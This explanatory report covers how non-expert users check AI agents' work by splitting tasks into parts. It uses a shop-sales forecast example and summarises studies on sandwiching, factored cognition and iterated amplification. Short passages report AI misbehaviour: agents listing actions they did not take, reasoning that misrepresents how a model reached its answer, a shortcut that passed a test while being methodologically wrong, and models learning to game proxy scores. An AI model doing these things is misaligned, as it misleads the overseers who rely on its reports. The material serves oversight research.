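# Task decomposition by non-expert users as an informal way of overseeing AI

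## What it means to check a model's work step by step

Task decomposition means splitting a task, or an answer to it, into smaller parts that someone can do or judge separately. One of its uses with AI systems is informal oversight, because a person who cannot judge a long answer as a whole may still be able to judge pieces of it. AI safety researchers have a strict version called factored cognition. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session, describes it as breaking hard reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ordinary users work more loosely, splitting the work where they can and checking the parts they understand.

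For example, a shop owner who sells chocolates and gifts keeps a spreadsheet of about 31,200 rows, one for every sale since January 2024. In December 2026 she asks an AI agent (a model that can run programs and operate software, as well as write replies) to forecast her monthly sales for the first half of 2027, so that she knows how much stock to order. The agent writes and runs some code, which she cannot read, and returns a chart, a table and a short explanation. It forecasts sales of £21,700 for March 2027.

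Her quickest option is a whole-output check, which means judging the finished result without going through its parts. She remembers that last March brought in about £21,000. The new figure is slightly higher and the chart has the right shape, so she accepts it. She would have rejected a forecast of £217,000, but this kind of check only catches errors big enough to make the answer look odd.

She could also check the work in parts. Judging one part on its own is a step check, and she can do several without knowing any code. She asks which rows the agent used. It used 29,400 and dropped 1,800. She opens the dropped rows and recognises them as sales from her Saturday market stall, where the card reader writes dates in a different format. She then asks what the agent assumed. It assumed that sales would keep growing by 10% a year, but she knows that a good part of last year's growth came from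 a rival across the street closing down. Finally, she recomputes one figure by hand. The agent calculated £19,700 for March 2026. She filters the spreadsheet to that month, adds up the column and gets £21,300, which is higher because it includes the market stall sales.

Last, she checks whether anything is missing. This is harder because a missing step doesn't appear on the screen. The week before Easter is one of her busiest. Easter fell on 5 April in 2026 and falls on 28 March in 2027, so some of the trade she had last April will come in March this time, and no step in the agent's work allows for that.

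The £21,700 forecast looked right partly because two mistakes had opposite effects. Omitting the stall sales lowered it, and the generous growth rate raised it.

Her step checks are not equally reliable, though. She did the sum herself without relying on anything the agent told her, but the agent wrote the list of assumptions, which may be incomplete or not match what the code did. *AGISF Week 4* similarly warns that the reasoning models write out before an answer can misrepresent the real basis of that answer.

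### Why the user now sees so little of the work

A few years ago the owner would have got a formula from a chatbot and pasted it in herself, seeing each stage as she went, but agents now do the whole job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems now handle clearly specified research jobs when a person directs them, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications and carrying out multi-step workflows.

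Figures like "a few days" refer to human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by a group that evaluates AI agents, defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It also reports that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. In much less than a day, an agent can therefore give the owner a human workday's worth of decisions that she did not watch it make, all at once.

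The finished work still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Fortune (2026) reported that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI's agents worked on for four to eight hours. These people were AI researchers, who presumably could tell when a run was going wrong, but a shop owner often can't.

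The owner is not an expert in code or forecasting, but she knows more than anyone else about the market stall, the rival shop and Easter, and the agent lacks that knowledge. METR points out that its test tasks are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the project. It compares the agent's position to that of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Checking each step helps the owner mostly where she can use what she knows to judge the agent's work.

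### Who makes the split, and when

In the example so far, the owner chose the parts herself. The designer of a tool can also choose them, for example by building a forecasting product that always shows the data, the assumptions and the calculation in separate panels. The model can choose them too, by listing the steps it took or plans to take.

It matters who splits the work into steps, because the steps reflect what that person or model knows. The owner bases her questions on her knowledge of the shop, but she may not know that date formats often cause trouble. A designer may know about date formats but not that this particular shop has a stall. The model can tailor its list to the job, but if it left Easter out of the forecast, it will probably leave it out of the list of things to check too.

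The owner can also split the task at different moments. She can list the parts in her request, asking the agent to use every row, report what it drops, and treat Easter separately, but this covers only what she thinks of in advance. The agent can also show her an execution plan, the list of steps it says it will take, and wait for her approval. She could then notice the missing Easter step before work on the forecast begins, but she could not have learned about the 1,800 rows from a plan, because the trouble with the dates only turned up when the code ran. When she reviews the result, all the faults are there to find, but she has to look for them among everything else the agent produced. Some tools move part of that review earlier with checkpoints, where the system stops mid-task so the user can inspect the work so far.

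Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue for splitting tasks early in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They describe two gaps when non-experts direct capable models. Users leave out requirements because they lack knowledge or time, and later they cannot efficiently check the long output. Waiting until the end is a problem, they argue, because by then the model has built everything on its first misreading of the request.

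Their system starts from a short request for a website, such as a recipe-sharing platform, and breaks it into a tree of small decisions before anyone writes code. The researchers fixed the five main branches and the model added the smaller ones. Designers and models commonly share the work this way in practice. At each decision, the user picked or ranked options, or said they didn't care or didn't know. With GPT-5 writing the requirements document, the result met 67% of what the user wanted, compared with 50% after an ordinary free-form chat and 48% when OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote the document without asking anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advantage over asking nothing shrank to about two percentage points.

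In these comparisons, another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user, and the score measured how well the document matched the user's wishes. The results are good evidence that small questions help reveal what people want, but they provide no evidence about catching mistakes, because nobody counted the mistakes.

### Wrong answers accepted, right answers refused

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. The owner overrelies when she orders her March stock based on the incorrect £21,700 figure. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Suppose a hotel placed a large one-off order in June 2026 and the agent correctly excludes it, so the forecast for June 2027 is well below the previous June's sales. The owner sees the drop, assumes it is a mistake, ignores the forecast and orders too much. Checking the steps can cause underreliance as easily as prevent it, because a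 list of excluded sales looks alarming to someone who doesn't see why the agent excluded them.

Omission errors are especially difficult for anyone checking work in parts. An omission error is a needed step, condition or consideration that is missing from the decomposition, as Easter was from the agent's list. The owner could approve every step on the list, be right each time, and still get a bad forecast for March. She found the gap only because she stopped reading the list and thought about her year.

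An integration error is a fault in how parts fit together. Suppose one step removes refunded sales from the data, and a later step takes 4% off the forecast to allow for refunds. Together they subtract refunds twice, but a reviewer who checks each step separately will find nothing wrong, because each is reasonable by itself.

A user can therefore decompose a task without catching an error in it. For the owner to catch the missing stall sales, the split has to contain a part where the loss shows. She then has to look at that part, notice that something is off, trust her own judgement over the agent's tidy explanation, and get the forecast corrected. She can fail at any of these points even if she split the task well. Counting how many people break up their requests measures only the start of this process. Asking people how confident they feel afterwards doesn't measure whether they caught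 errors, because confidence can rise whether or not the errors are gone.

A fair test of a reviewer has to count the good work they rejected as well as the errors they caught, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

### Testing oversight where someone knows the answer

In December the owner can't tell whether her checks worked. She will have the real March figure by April, but that figure also depends on weather and luck, so it won't show whether the forecast was sound. Researchers who want to measure error detection therefore need tasks whose answers are already known, such as exam questions with a key. They can also put a mistake into the AI output, called a planted error, and see whether people find it. For instance, they could delete the stall rows.

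The same need arises in research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let overseers reliably supervise AI systems more capable than they are. If the overseer is weaker than the system, it is hard to judge whether the oversight succeeded. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took up an answer called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts supervise the model using the method under test, without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. For the shop, that would mean giving owners the agent and the spreadsheet but no help from a data analyst, then having an analyst score the forecasts the owners had approved.

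Sandwiching tests methods while experts can still grade the results. Researchers hope to find methods that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, so that people can rely on them later, when no expert is good enough to do so.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each of two tasks, and gave them a chat assistant built by Anthropic, a 52-billion-parameter model that is far weaker than anything in use in late 2026. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in the time. The researchers left out one person from each group who did so well unaided that there was no gap for the model to fill. The remaining eight produced these results, shown as the percentage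 of questions answered correctly:

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57 | 59 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| People using the model | 75 | 77 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People using the model did much better than the model alone, and much better than they did without it. Nobody had told them how to use it, and several of the habits they settled on were forms of task decomposition. On the exam questions, they asked for individual facts and definitions before asking about the whole problem. One participant said this kept them from being primed by a false answer. They also turned each multiple-choice option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to expose inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the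 answer, then looked for that quotation in the text.

Participants' confidence also rose, though not always in proportion to their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54% without the model to 80% with it. The answers that the group as a whole was most certain of, at 99% confidence, were right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible and they knew too little to object, which is the kind of overreliance that sandwiching is meant to expose.

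The researchers also showed people the correct answer after every question, which the shop owner will never get. They scored final answers but didn't track which of the model's errors people noticed along the way. Participants could choose whether to split the questions, so the results can't separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of having a model to talk to.

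## How people check AI output when nobody tells them how

The shop owner in the forecasting example opened the dropped rows before she had any reason to doubt her forecast, which seems to be unusual. When people describe how they check AI output, they mostly mention looking things up elsewhere. The people researchers have observed mostly went through the work step by step only after the result seemed odd to them.

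### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. The paper appeared in September 2026, but people took the survey in May 2025, and it used a chatbot as its example of generative AI, so their answers provide little evidence about agents.

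Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers then asked, in an open question, whether people check the results, and if so why and how. They received 951 answers, almost exactly the number of respondents who said they use generative AI at all, and set aside 61 as irrelevant. The other 890 included these replies, with some people in more than one row:

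| What people wrote | Number | Share of 890 answers |
|---|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 669 | 75% |
| They gave a general "yes" | 250 | 28% |
| They "always" check | 117 | 13% |
| They compare the result with other sources | 226 | 25% |
| They check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 99 | 11% |
| They check rarely or never | 216 | 24% |

The 75% is a share of the people who answered, most of whom were presumably users. The 669 people in that 75% make up 45% of the whole sample.

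People usually checked AI output with a search engine or a website. Some opened the links the AI had given them, a few put the same question to a second AI tool, and others asked someone who knew the subject. Some read the text over for tone, grammar and relevance. None of these methods is task decomposition, and nobody described working through an answer part by part. Looking up a single date from a long answer comes closest, because it means picking out one part and judging it.

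Looking things up also only works when the answer exists somewhere else. The shop owner can search for the date of Easter, but not for what she will sell in March. This favourite method therefore helps less as AI systems do more work that is particular to one person. Some respondents asked the researchers how they were supposed to double-check, which suggests they wanted a better method.

### Why the real figure is probably lower

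Saying "yes" takes no effort, and 250 people did little more than that. Checking is also seen as responsible, so some people will say they do it when they rarely do. Kelley and colleagues list as a weakness of their survey that respondents tend to give the first acceptable answer that comes to mind. "At least sometimes" also covers both someone who verifies every figure and someone who once checked an answer about a restaurant.

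The reasons people gave for not checking AI output suggest that they often skipped it. Some used AI only for things that didn't matter much. Some trusted the AI, in a few cases because they had checked a lot at first and found it reliable. Others said that checking would use up the time they had hoped to save.

When people honestly report checking an answer, their report doesn't show whether they found anything. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots that give false information, distinguish scepticism (suspecting that an answer needs checking) from verification, and verification from later reliance on the answer. They also distinguish trying to verify from succeeding. A person can be sceptical and never check, or check and miss the error. Kelley and colleagues' question covers only whether people tried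 to check.

Little research examines how people check AI output without instructions. Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list measured reliance, and only six looked at verification. The reviewers warn against using people's own reports as a substitute for observing what they do. In one experiment they cover, people shopping for a car with an AI search tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

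### What usage logs record

Conversation logs record what people typed, so they don't rely on self-report. In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic compared 8,424 conversations with its model Claude in which the user went back and refined the work with 1,406 in which the user didn't. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the first group and 3.2% of the second, and pointed out missing context in 22.8% and 5.7%. Across both groups, users questioned the reasoning in about 16% of conversations.

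That is far below 75%, but Kelley and colleagues counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. Anthropic's logs also don't include searches that users run in a new tab. Still, users asked how the model got its answer, which is where many step checks begin, in only a minority of the logged conversations.

Refining the work may make people more critical, but noticing mistakes could just as well lead them to refine the work, since complaining about a mistake is itself a way of refining it. Longer conversations also give people more chances to question something. Anthropic counted users' critical remarks but did not measure whether the users were right.

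Users seem to scrutinise finished products less. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that when a conversation produced a polished output, such as a document or a piece of code, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. Afterwards, they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question the reasoning (3.1) or identify missing context (5.2). Anthropic notes that these are correlations. People may have tested the code or read the document outside the chat.

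A user can specify the goal and format of the finished product in detail without thinking about the steps needed to produce it, as the owner would if she asked for a monthly forecast in a table with a line chart. The extra effort at the start therefore doesn't necessarily involve splitting the task in advance.

### What happens when the system asks first

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default asked for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so users judge one small action at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

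Anthropic used the 97% figure to argue for a setting that lets the agent ask for approval less often, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a habit. It also says that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. To tell whether people were reading the requests, one would need to know how many of the bad commands they approved.

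A permission request also covers less than a step check, because the user decides only whether the agent may run a certain script. The shop owner could reasonably approve the script that read her spreadsheet without learning that it was about to drop the 1,800 rows.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they let it do more without approving each action. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, puts the share above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Over the same span, the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have stopped judging each action beforehand and started stepping in when they see something go wrong. They may also give the agent harder jobs,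 which go wrong more often.

### Analysts who lost track of the assumptions

Researchers can't tell from logs what people looked at or why, so they have sat with small numbers of users and asked them to think aloud.

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) began *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* with a study of 15 people from their own research institute who regularly analysed data in Python. Each had about an hour for one task, such as merging five years of national happiness scores or finding patterns in New York Airbnb listings. They used ChatGPT with Noteable, a plugin that ran the code ChatGPT wrote and returned the results.

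The 15 people wrote 301 prompts. The researchers classed 35% as steering (telling the AI to change what it was doing or how) and 19% as helping with verification. Another 25% explored the data, and 7% asked for an explanation of the code or the results. In 36 prompts, people corrected an assumption the AI had made. People most often checked by reading the code and looking at its output, which the shop owner can't do. This takes no prompt, so the 19% understates how much people checked.

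Some of the verification prompts were in effect step checks. One analyst saw that the United States was missing from every map and asked whether it was missing from the data files too. The answer would show whether the country was absent from the original data or had been lost in later processing. Some exploratory prompts came closer to looking for problems before they appeared in the output. Another analyst, for example, asked which country names were inconsistent, which is useful to know before merging files by country.

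ChatGPT already split the work into pieces by writing and running the code in successive blocks, but the work was still hard to check. A session averaged 20 messages from the AI, and a typical reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. The longest had 152 lines of code. People lost track of the assumptions that had built up and struggled to find and fix them. They asked for an undo button and, without one, typed requests to undo the last step, or to forget the earlier data cleaning and start again.

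An assumption made in one step can affect later steps. If the AI decides in its third message to drop incomplete rows, every later chart depends on that decision, but the code that draws each chart doesn't show it. The tools that Kazemitabaar and colleagues later built from these findings display the assumptions and let users edit them.

This study shows what skilled analysts tried to do and where they got stuck. It doesn't measure how well they caught mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many the analysts missed.

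### Looking for the first wrong step

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested small questions for planning websites, watched eight people supervise real agents that made their own mistakes. Each participant did five tasks, for 40 trials in total. They used Manus to plan a trip and to fill a shopping cart with pizza ingredients, ChatGPT Agent to turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and to edit an image, and Browser Use to play the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers randomly assigned the first four tasks to Manus and ChatGPT Agent.

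Most trials followed the same course, which the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo:

1. The user compares the final screen with what they expected.
2. If it doesn't match, they skim the history to get an idea of what happened, then go through it from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. They tell the agent what to do differently at that step.
4. The agent does the work again from there.

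People confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnose problems in 35, and gave a correction in 33. In two invoice trials, they instead downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves because the errors were small. Two people who knew Overcooked well went straight to the moments where a game usually goes wrong.

In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two involved hotel bookings, where the agent had sometimes picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants couldn't say whether that counted as an error. The other three involved Overcooked. Participants saw that something had gone wrong and looked for the cause, but they passed over the first mistake because the agent had kept going and they expected it to correct the mistake later.

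The history they were reading could also mislead them. The agent's most frequent error was listing a different action from the one it took. In one case it listed the start date of a trip as 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so someone who read only the list would have approved that step.

This order of events depends heavily on the instructions. Zhou and colleagues told participants to check every step in the first task and to wait until the end in the other four, so the study doesn't show whether people left to themselves would have looked earlier. It is better evidence of how they search once they know something is wrong. The five misses can't be turned into a detection rate, because the researchers don't report how many of the 40 trials contained an error.

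Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end. One said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. Zhou and colleagues then built a model of when an agent should stop for a check, based on how long each stage of the pattern takes.

### Spreadsheet users with a researcher at the keyboard

The participants in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) were more like the shop owner. All 15 used spreadsheets, and seven had never programmed. They included an account officer, a consultant, a nursing student and two software engineers. They brought their own problems, such as comparing flats to rent or setting up a form for business expenses, and worked on them with Microsoft's Bing Chat.

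People commonly checked an answer by following its references. Several tested what they received. One would try a generated formula directly on their own data, and another ran generated statistics code on test data first to see whether the results made sense. Testing works well for people who can't read code, because they only have to recognise a sensible result. However, it doesn't require decomposing the task, and it has the usual weakness of a whole-output check.

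One participant split the work only after asking for an entire strategy for analysing bicycle hire data. They then narrowed their questions to what they needed in order to get a more useful answer, and any help this gave with checking was a by-product. Others had trouble breaking a goal into smaller ones, and some liked Bing Chat because it laid out the steps for them. This makes it easier to get started, but the user then checks the work against a list that came from the model.

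Participants in the study by Drosos and colleagues told a researcher what they wanted from the AI, and the researcher typed it in, sometimes after rewording it or suggesting what to ask next. The researchers could also add stock phrases, one of which asked Bing Chat to cite its sources. People who see references are more likely to follow them, so following references was popular partly because of how the study was set up. Drosos and colleagues recorded how participants talked about checking and what they tried, but did not score the errors participants caught.

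### Academics who meant to check later

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, interfered less. They watched 16 researchers (11 PhD students and five postdocs) do something they had already planned to do with an AI tool, such as finding papers or summarising one. The study excluded programming tasks. Most participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and others used Gemini, Perplexity or Copilot. They knew the study was about how they looked for information, but not that it was about checking.

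People most often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. One participant noticed that a summary had merged two items from a list in the original paper, and went back to the paper. Prior knowledge could also stop people from checking, because a familiar name or idea made the whole answer feel safe. Participants checked selected points in summaries of papers they knew. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers as they were, seeing less reason to look further even though they were less able to notice errors by reading.

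Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a thesis or an article. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this may never happen. One participant checked a quotation, found it in the source, and didn't check the next two, although one correct quotation is weak evidence that the others are correct.

Their tasks did fall into parts, which the researchers describe as a tree of sub-tasks. A participant might ask whether a paper existed, whether the journal was respectable, whether the paper was relevant and whether it supported the claim, and each question needed a different kind of check. These questions came from routine academic work and were not invented for the AI's answer. Someone without academic training may not know that a real paper with a suitable title can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

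One case closely resembles the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, although nobody had told the participant to wait until the end. The participant had asked for papers about the use of storytelling in designing for health conditions, and noticed that the second answer didn't contain any. They went back through the conversation, first suspecting their own wording, and found that the first answer hadn't offered any either. They had missed this because its opening paragraph repeated the request and so mentioned storytelling.

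Step checks also went wrong. The same participant opened a paper that the tool Consensus had wrongly labelled a systematic review, believed the label, and discarded the paper because they didn't want reviews. Although they checked the paper individually, they relied on a description from the system they were checking.

When people thought aloud, they described the decisions they were aware of making but did not mention most of their quick decisions not to check. Observers can also see someone search the sources much more easily than they can see someone simply believe a paragraph, so studies like this one probably make people look more careful than they are.

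### Specialists who know where to look

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes people whose job is to check AI agents. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team reviews the results and records after the agents have run, rather than watching them work.

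In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies move with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent instead used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its number. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

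A whole-output check could not have caught this, even against the correct answer. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong figure. This is the clearest case in this group of studies of a check on the steps finding something that a check on the result had missed. The team found it because they routinely go through the records.

The same researcher had a quick test for another task, in which the agent labeled when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, an earlier step went wrong and there is no point in looking at the labels. He didn't have to follow every calculation, because he checked an intermediate result and knew what a correct one looks like. The owner made a similar check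 when she added up March 2026.

This test can miss integration errors. The labels come from combining the leg data with a second file that records when the fly is walking. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them shifts every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the plot still looks reasonable, so looking at the legs alone won't reveal the error.

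The laboratory also argued about how much of the work to split up beforehand. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the output, while a maximal one added the intermediate steps and details about the files. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The team worried that too much detail would give away the solution and spoil the test. Passi and Singh see a different problem for ordinary users, who gain little by delegating a job if they have to spell out every step.

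### Do people split the work before or after they notice a problem?

As far as these studies can show, people mostly check AI output after something seems wrong. The academics checked when an answer clashed with what they knew, and the analyst asked about the United States because it was missing from the maps. Some of the survey respondents said outright that they checked because they were suspicious. The agent users also fit this pattern, though the researchers had told them to wait.

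In the exceptions, people could compare the AI's work with a correct procedure or answer. The biologists knew the correct procedure before the agent started. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, who split up questions unprompted, saw the right answer each time, so they had a chance to learn that the model could mislead them.

Waiting for a sign of trouble is a sensible way to save effort, because the records of an agent's work can be very long, and few people would read one in full to check an answer that looked fine. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart.

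Checking the steps only when a forecast looks wrong saves effort, but it misses errors in forecasts that look fine. As a made-up example, suppose the owner receives 100 forecasts over the years and 20 are wrong, of which 12 look wrong and eight look fine. However good she is at checking steps, she can catch at most 12 of the 20, because she never checks the steps of the other eight. Used this way, task decomposition helps her find the cause of an error and repair it, but only if the forecast as a whole already looks wrong to her. Her £21,700 forecast for March, in which two mistakes partly cancelled out, would have been one of the eight.

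Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern about people who check only suspicious results, because they may not check output whose errors are all hard to spot. As systems improve, a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to be hard to spot.

### How little of this concerns laypeople

Of these studies, only the survey sampled the general public, and it relies on self-reports. Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched people who write Python, Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched academics, and Passi and Singh watched specialists in testing agents. Drosos and colleagues included people who didn't program, but a researcher typed for them. Zhou and colleagues chose several everyday tasks but don't report their eight participants' occupations.

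The differences matter because much of the checking depended on expertise. The analysts read code, and the academics knew which journals to trust. A layperson may have equally useful knowledge, as the owner does about her market stall, but these studies can't show whether people in her position think to use it.

Usage logs could cover far more people. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and asked whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It says it doesn't yet have a full answer. Directing an agent is also a different skill from noticing its mistakes, and logs don't record the mistakes that nobody noticed. To count those, researchers would have to plant errors in an agent's finished work and leave laypeople to check it in their own way, which none of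 these studies did.

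## Factored cognition, the formal version of the idea

People who check AI output informally usually see the whole job and go through its parts only when something bothers them. In factored cognition, which is stricter, someone splits the question at the start, whether or not anything looks wrong, and each worker sees only one small piece. Ought, a research organisation, was working on the idea by 2018. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as solving difficult problems with small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture".

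Ought explains this with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The person then gets 100 equally able assistants, who each have 15 minutes but work so fast that their answers come back immediately. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000. Ought wanted to know which questions such a group could answer, and which it could not answer however many levels it had.

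The pieces are small partly so that a model can learn from them. People seldom record how they think through a hard question, but they leave a record if they work through it as a series of short written tasks. Developers can train a model to imitate how people do those tasks and then run it many times.

### One question through a small tree

Take the shop owner's question about March 2027. The first worker doesn't open the spreadsheet. They write three smaller questions, and other workers split those again until each piece is easy. With invented figures for growth and for Easter, the result might look like this:

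- What will the shop sell in March 2027? About £23,400
  - What did it sell in March 2026? £21,300
    - What do the ordinary shop sales for that month add up to? £19,700
    - What do the market stall sales add up to? £1,600
  - How fast are sales growing, apart from one-off causes? 3% a year
    - How much did sales grow last year? 10%
    - How much of that came from the rival shop closing? 7 percentage points
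  - How much Easter trade moves from April into March? £1,500
    - When is Easter in each year? 5 April 2026 and 28 March 2027
    - How much extra did the shop take in early April 2026? £1,500

The workers at the bottom answer first. The one who adds up the stall sales gets £1,600 without knowing that anyone is making a forecast. One level up, another worker adds that to £19,700 and gets £21,300. At the top, the first worker raises this by 3%, adds £1,500 for Easter and gets about £23,400, roughly £1,700 more than the agent's forecast.

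Easter is in this tree only because the first worker thought of it, so a strict tree is as prone to omissions as the owner's own list of questions. The rival shop's closure is a different problem, because a worker who has only the spreadsheet can't estimate its effect, however small the question. The owner never wrote that information down.

### Training a model on the recombined answers

A tree like this needs a lot of workers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed using copies of a model for most of them and then training the model on the combined answers. They call the method iterated amplification. In its simplest form, each round has four steps:

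1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person repeats this a few times.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that combined answer directly when it receives the original question.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, without its help. The model learns to copy those answers. It can then answer the subquestions of slightly harder questions, the person combines its answers, and the model learns from the results. Each round breaks questions down by only one level, because the model has already learned to answer the subquestions in earlier rounds. A second model learns to imitate the person, so the person doesn't have to write every subquestion.

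Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. One used a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would be after, say, 40 shuffles. That question can be split by finding where the item is after 20 shuffles, and then where an item starting there ends up after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure for each task, compared with tens of millions of solved examples in ordinary training. However, a program did all the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

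The finished model doesn't use the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own way to an answer, generally without following the steps used in training. A model trained this way might give the owner a figure of £23,400 with no working for her to inspect. Other people would have done the checking beforehand, and she would have to trust that they did it well.

### Judging the process or the outcome

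Ought (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes from supervising process. Developers supervise outcomes by scoring the final result and adjusting the system until the scores improve. They supervise process by checking whether each step is the right thing to do. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

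To supervise the outcome, developers would have to wait until April 2027 and compare the owner's forecast with real sales. They could get a score sooner by asking shop owners whether they approve of their forecasts, but the faulty £21,700 figure would have passed, because the owner accepted it at first. A model trained on such approval would get better at producing forecasts that look right. Ought argues for supervising process because outcomes often arrive too late to be useful and a capable system may learn to game whatever score is used in their place.

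Ought also concedes that training on outcomes has tended to prevail. Developers can nearly always raise a given score by training the whole system on the final result, but its parts then no longer have separate meanings. Image recognition and language processing both moved to this kind of training. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) expected the same for language models unless someone built better tools for supervising the models' steps.

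Judging the steps only helps if the model used them to reach its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In one condition, the model wrote out a continuous chain of reasoning. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the strictest condition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

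| | Continuous reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after mistakes went into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints, in percentage points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

When mistakes in a model's reasoning rarely change its answer, the answer probably didn't depend much on that reasoning, and checking the steps would reveal little about it. Answering subquestions in separate contexts made the model rely more on its stated steps and made it harder to mislead, because a model that answers only a subquestion doesn't receive hints attached to the main question. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points. The model is old and no person reviewed its steps, so the numbers may differ for current systems, but users can copy the method. Some participants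 in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they restarted the conversation between questions.

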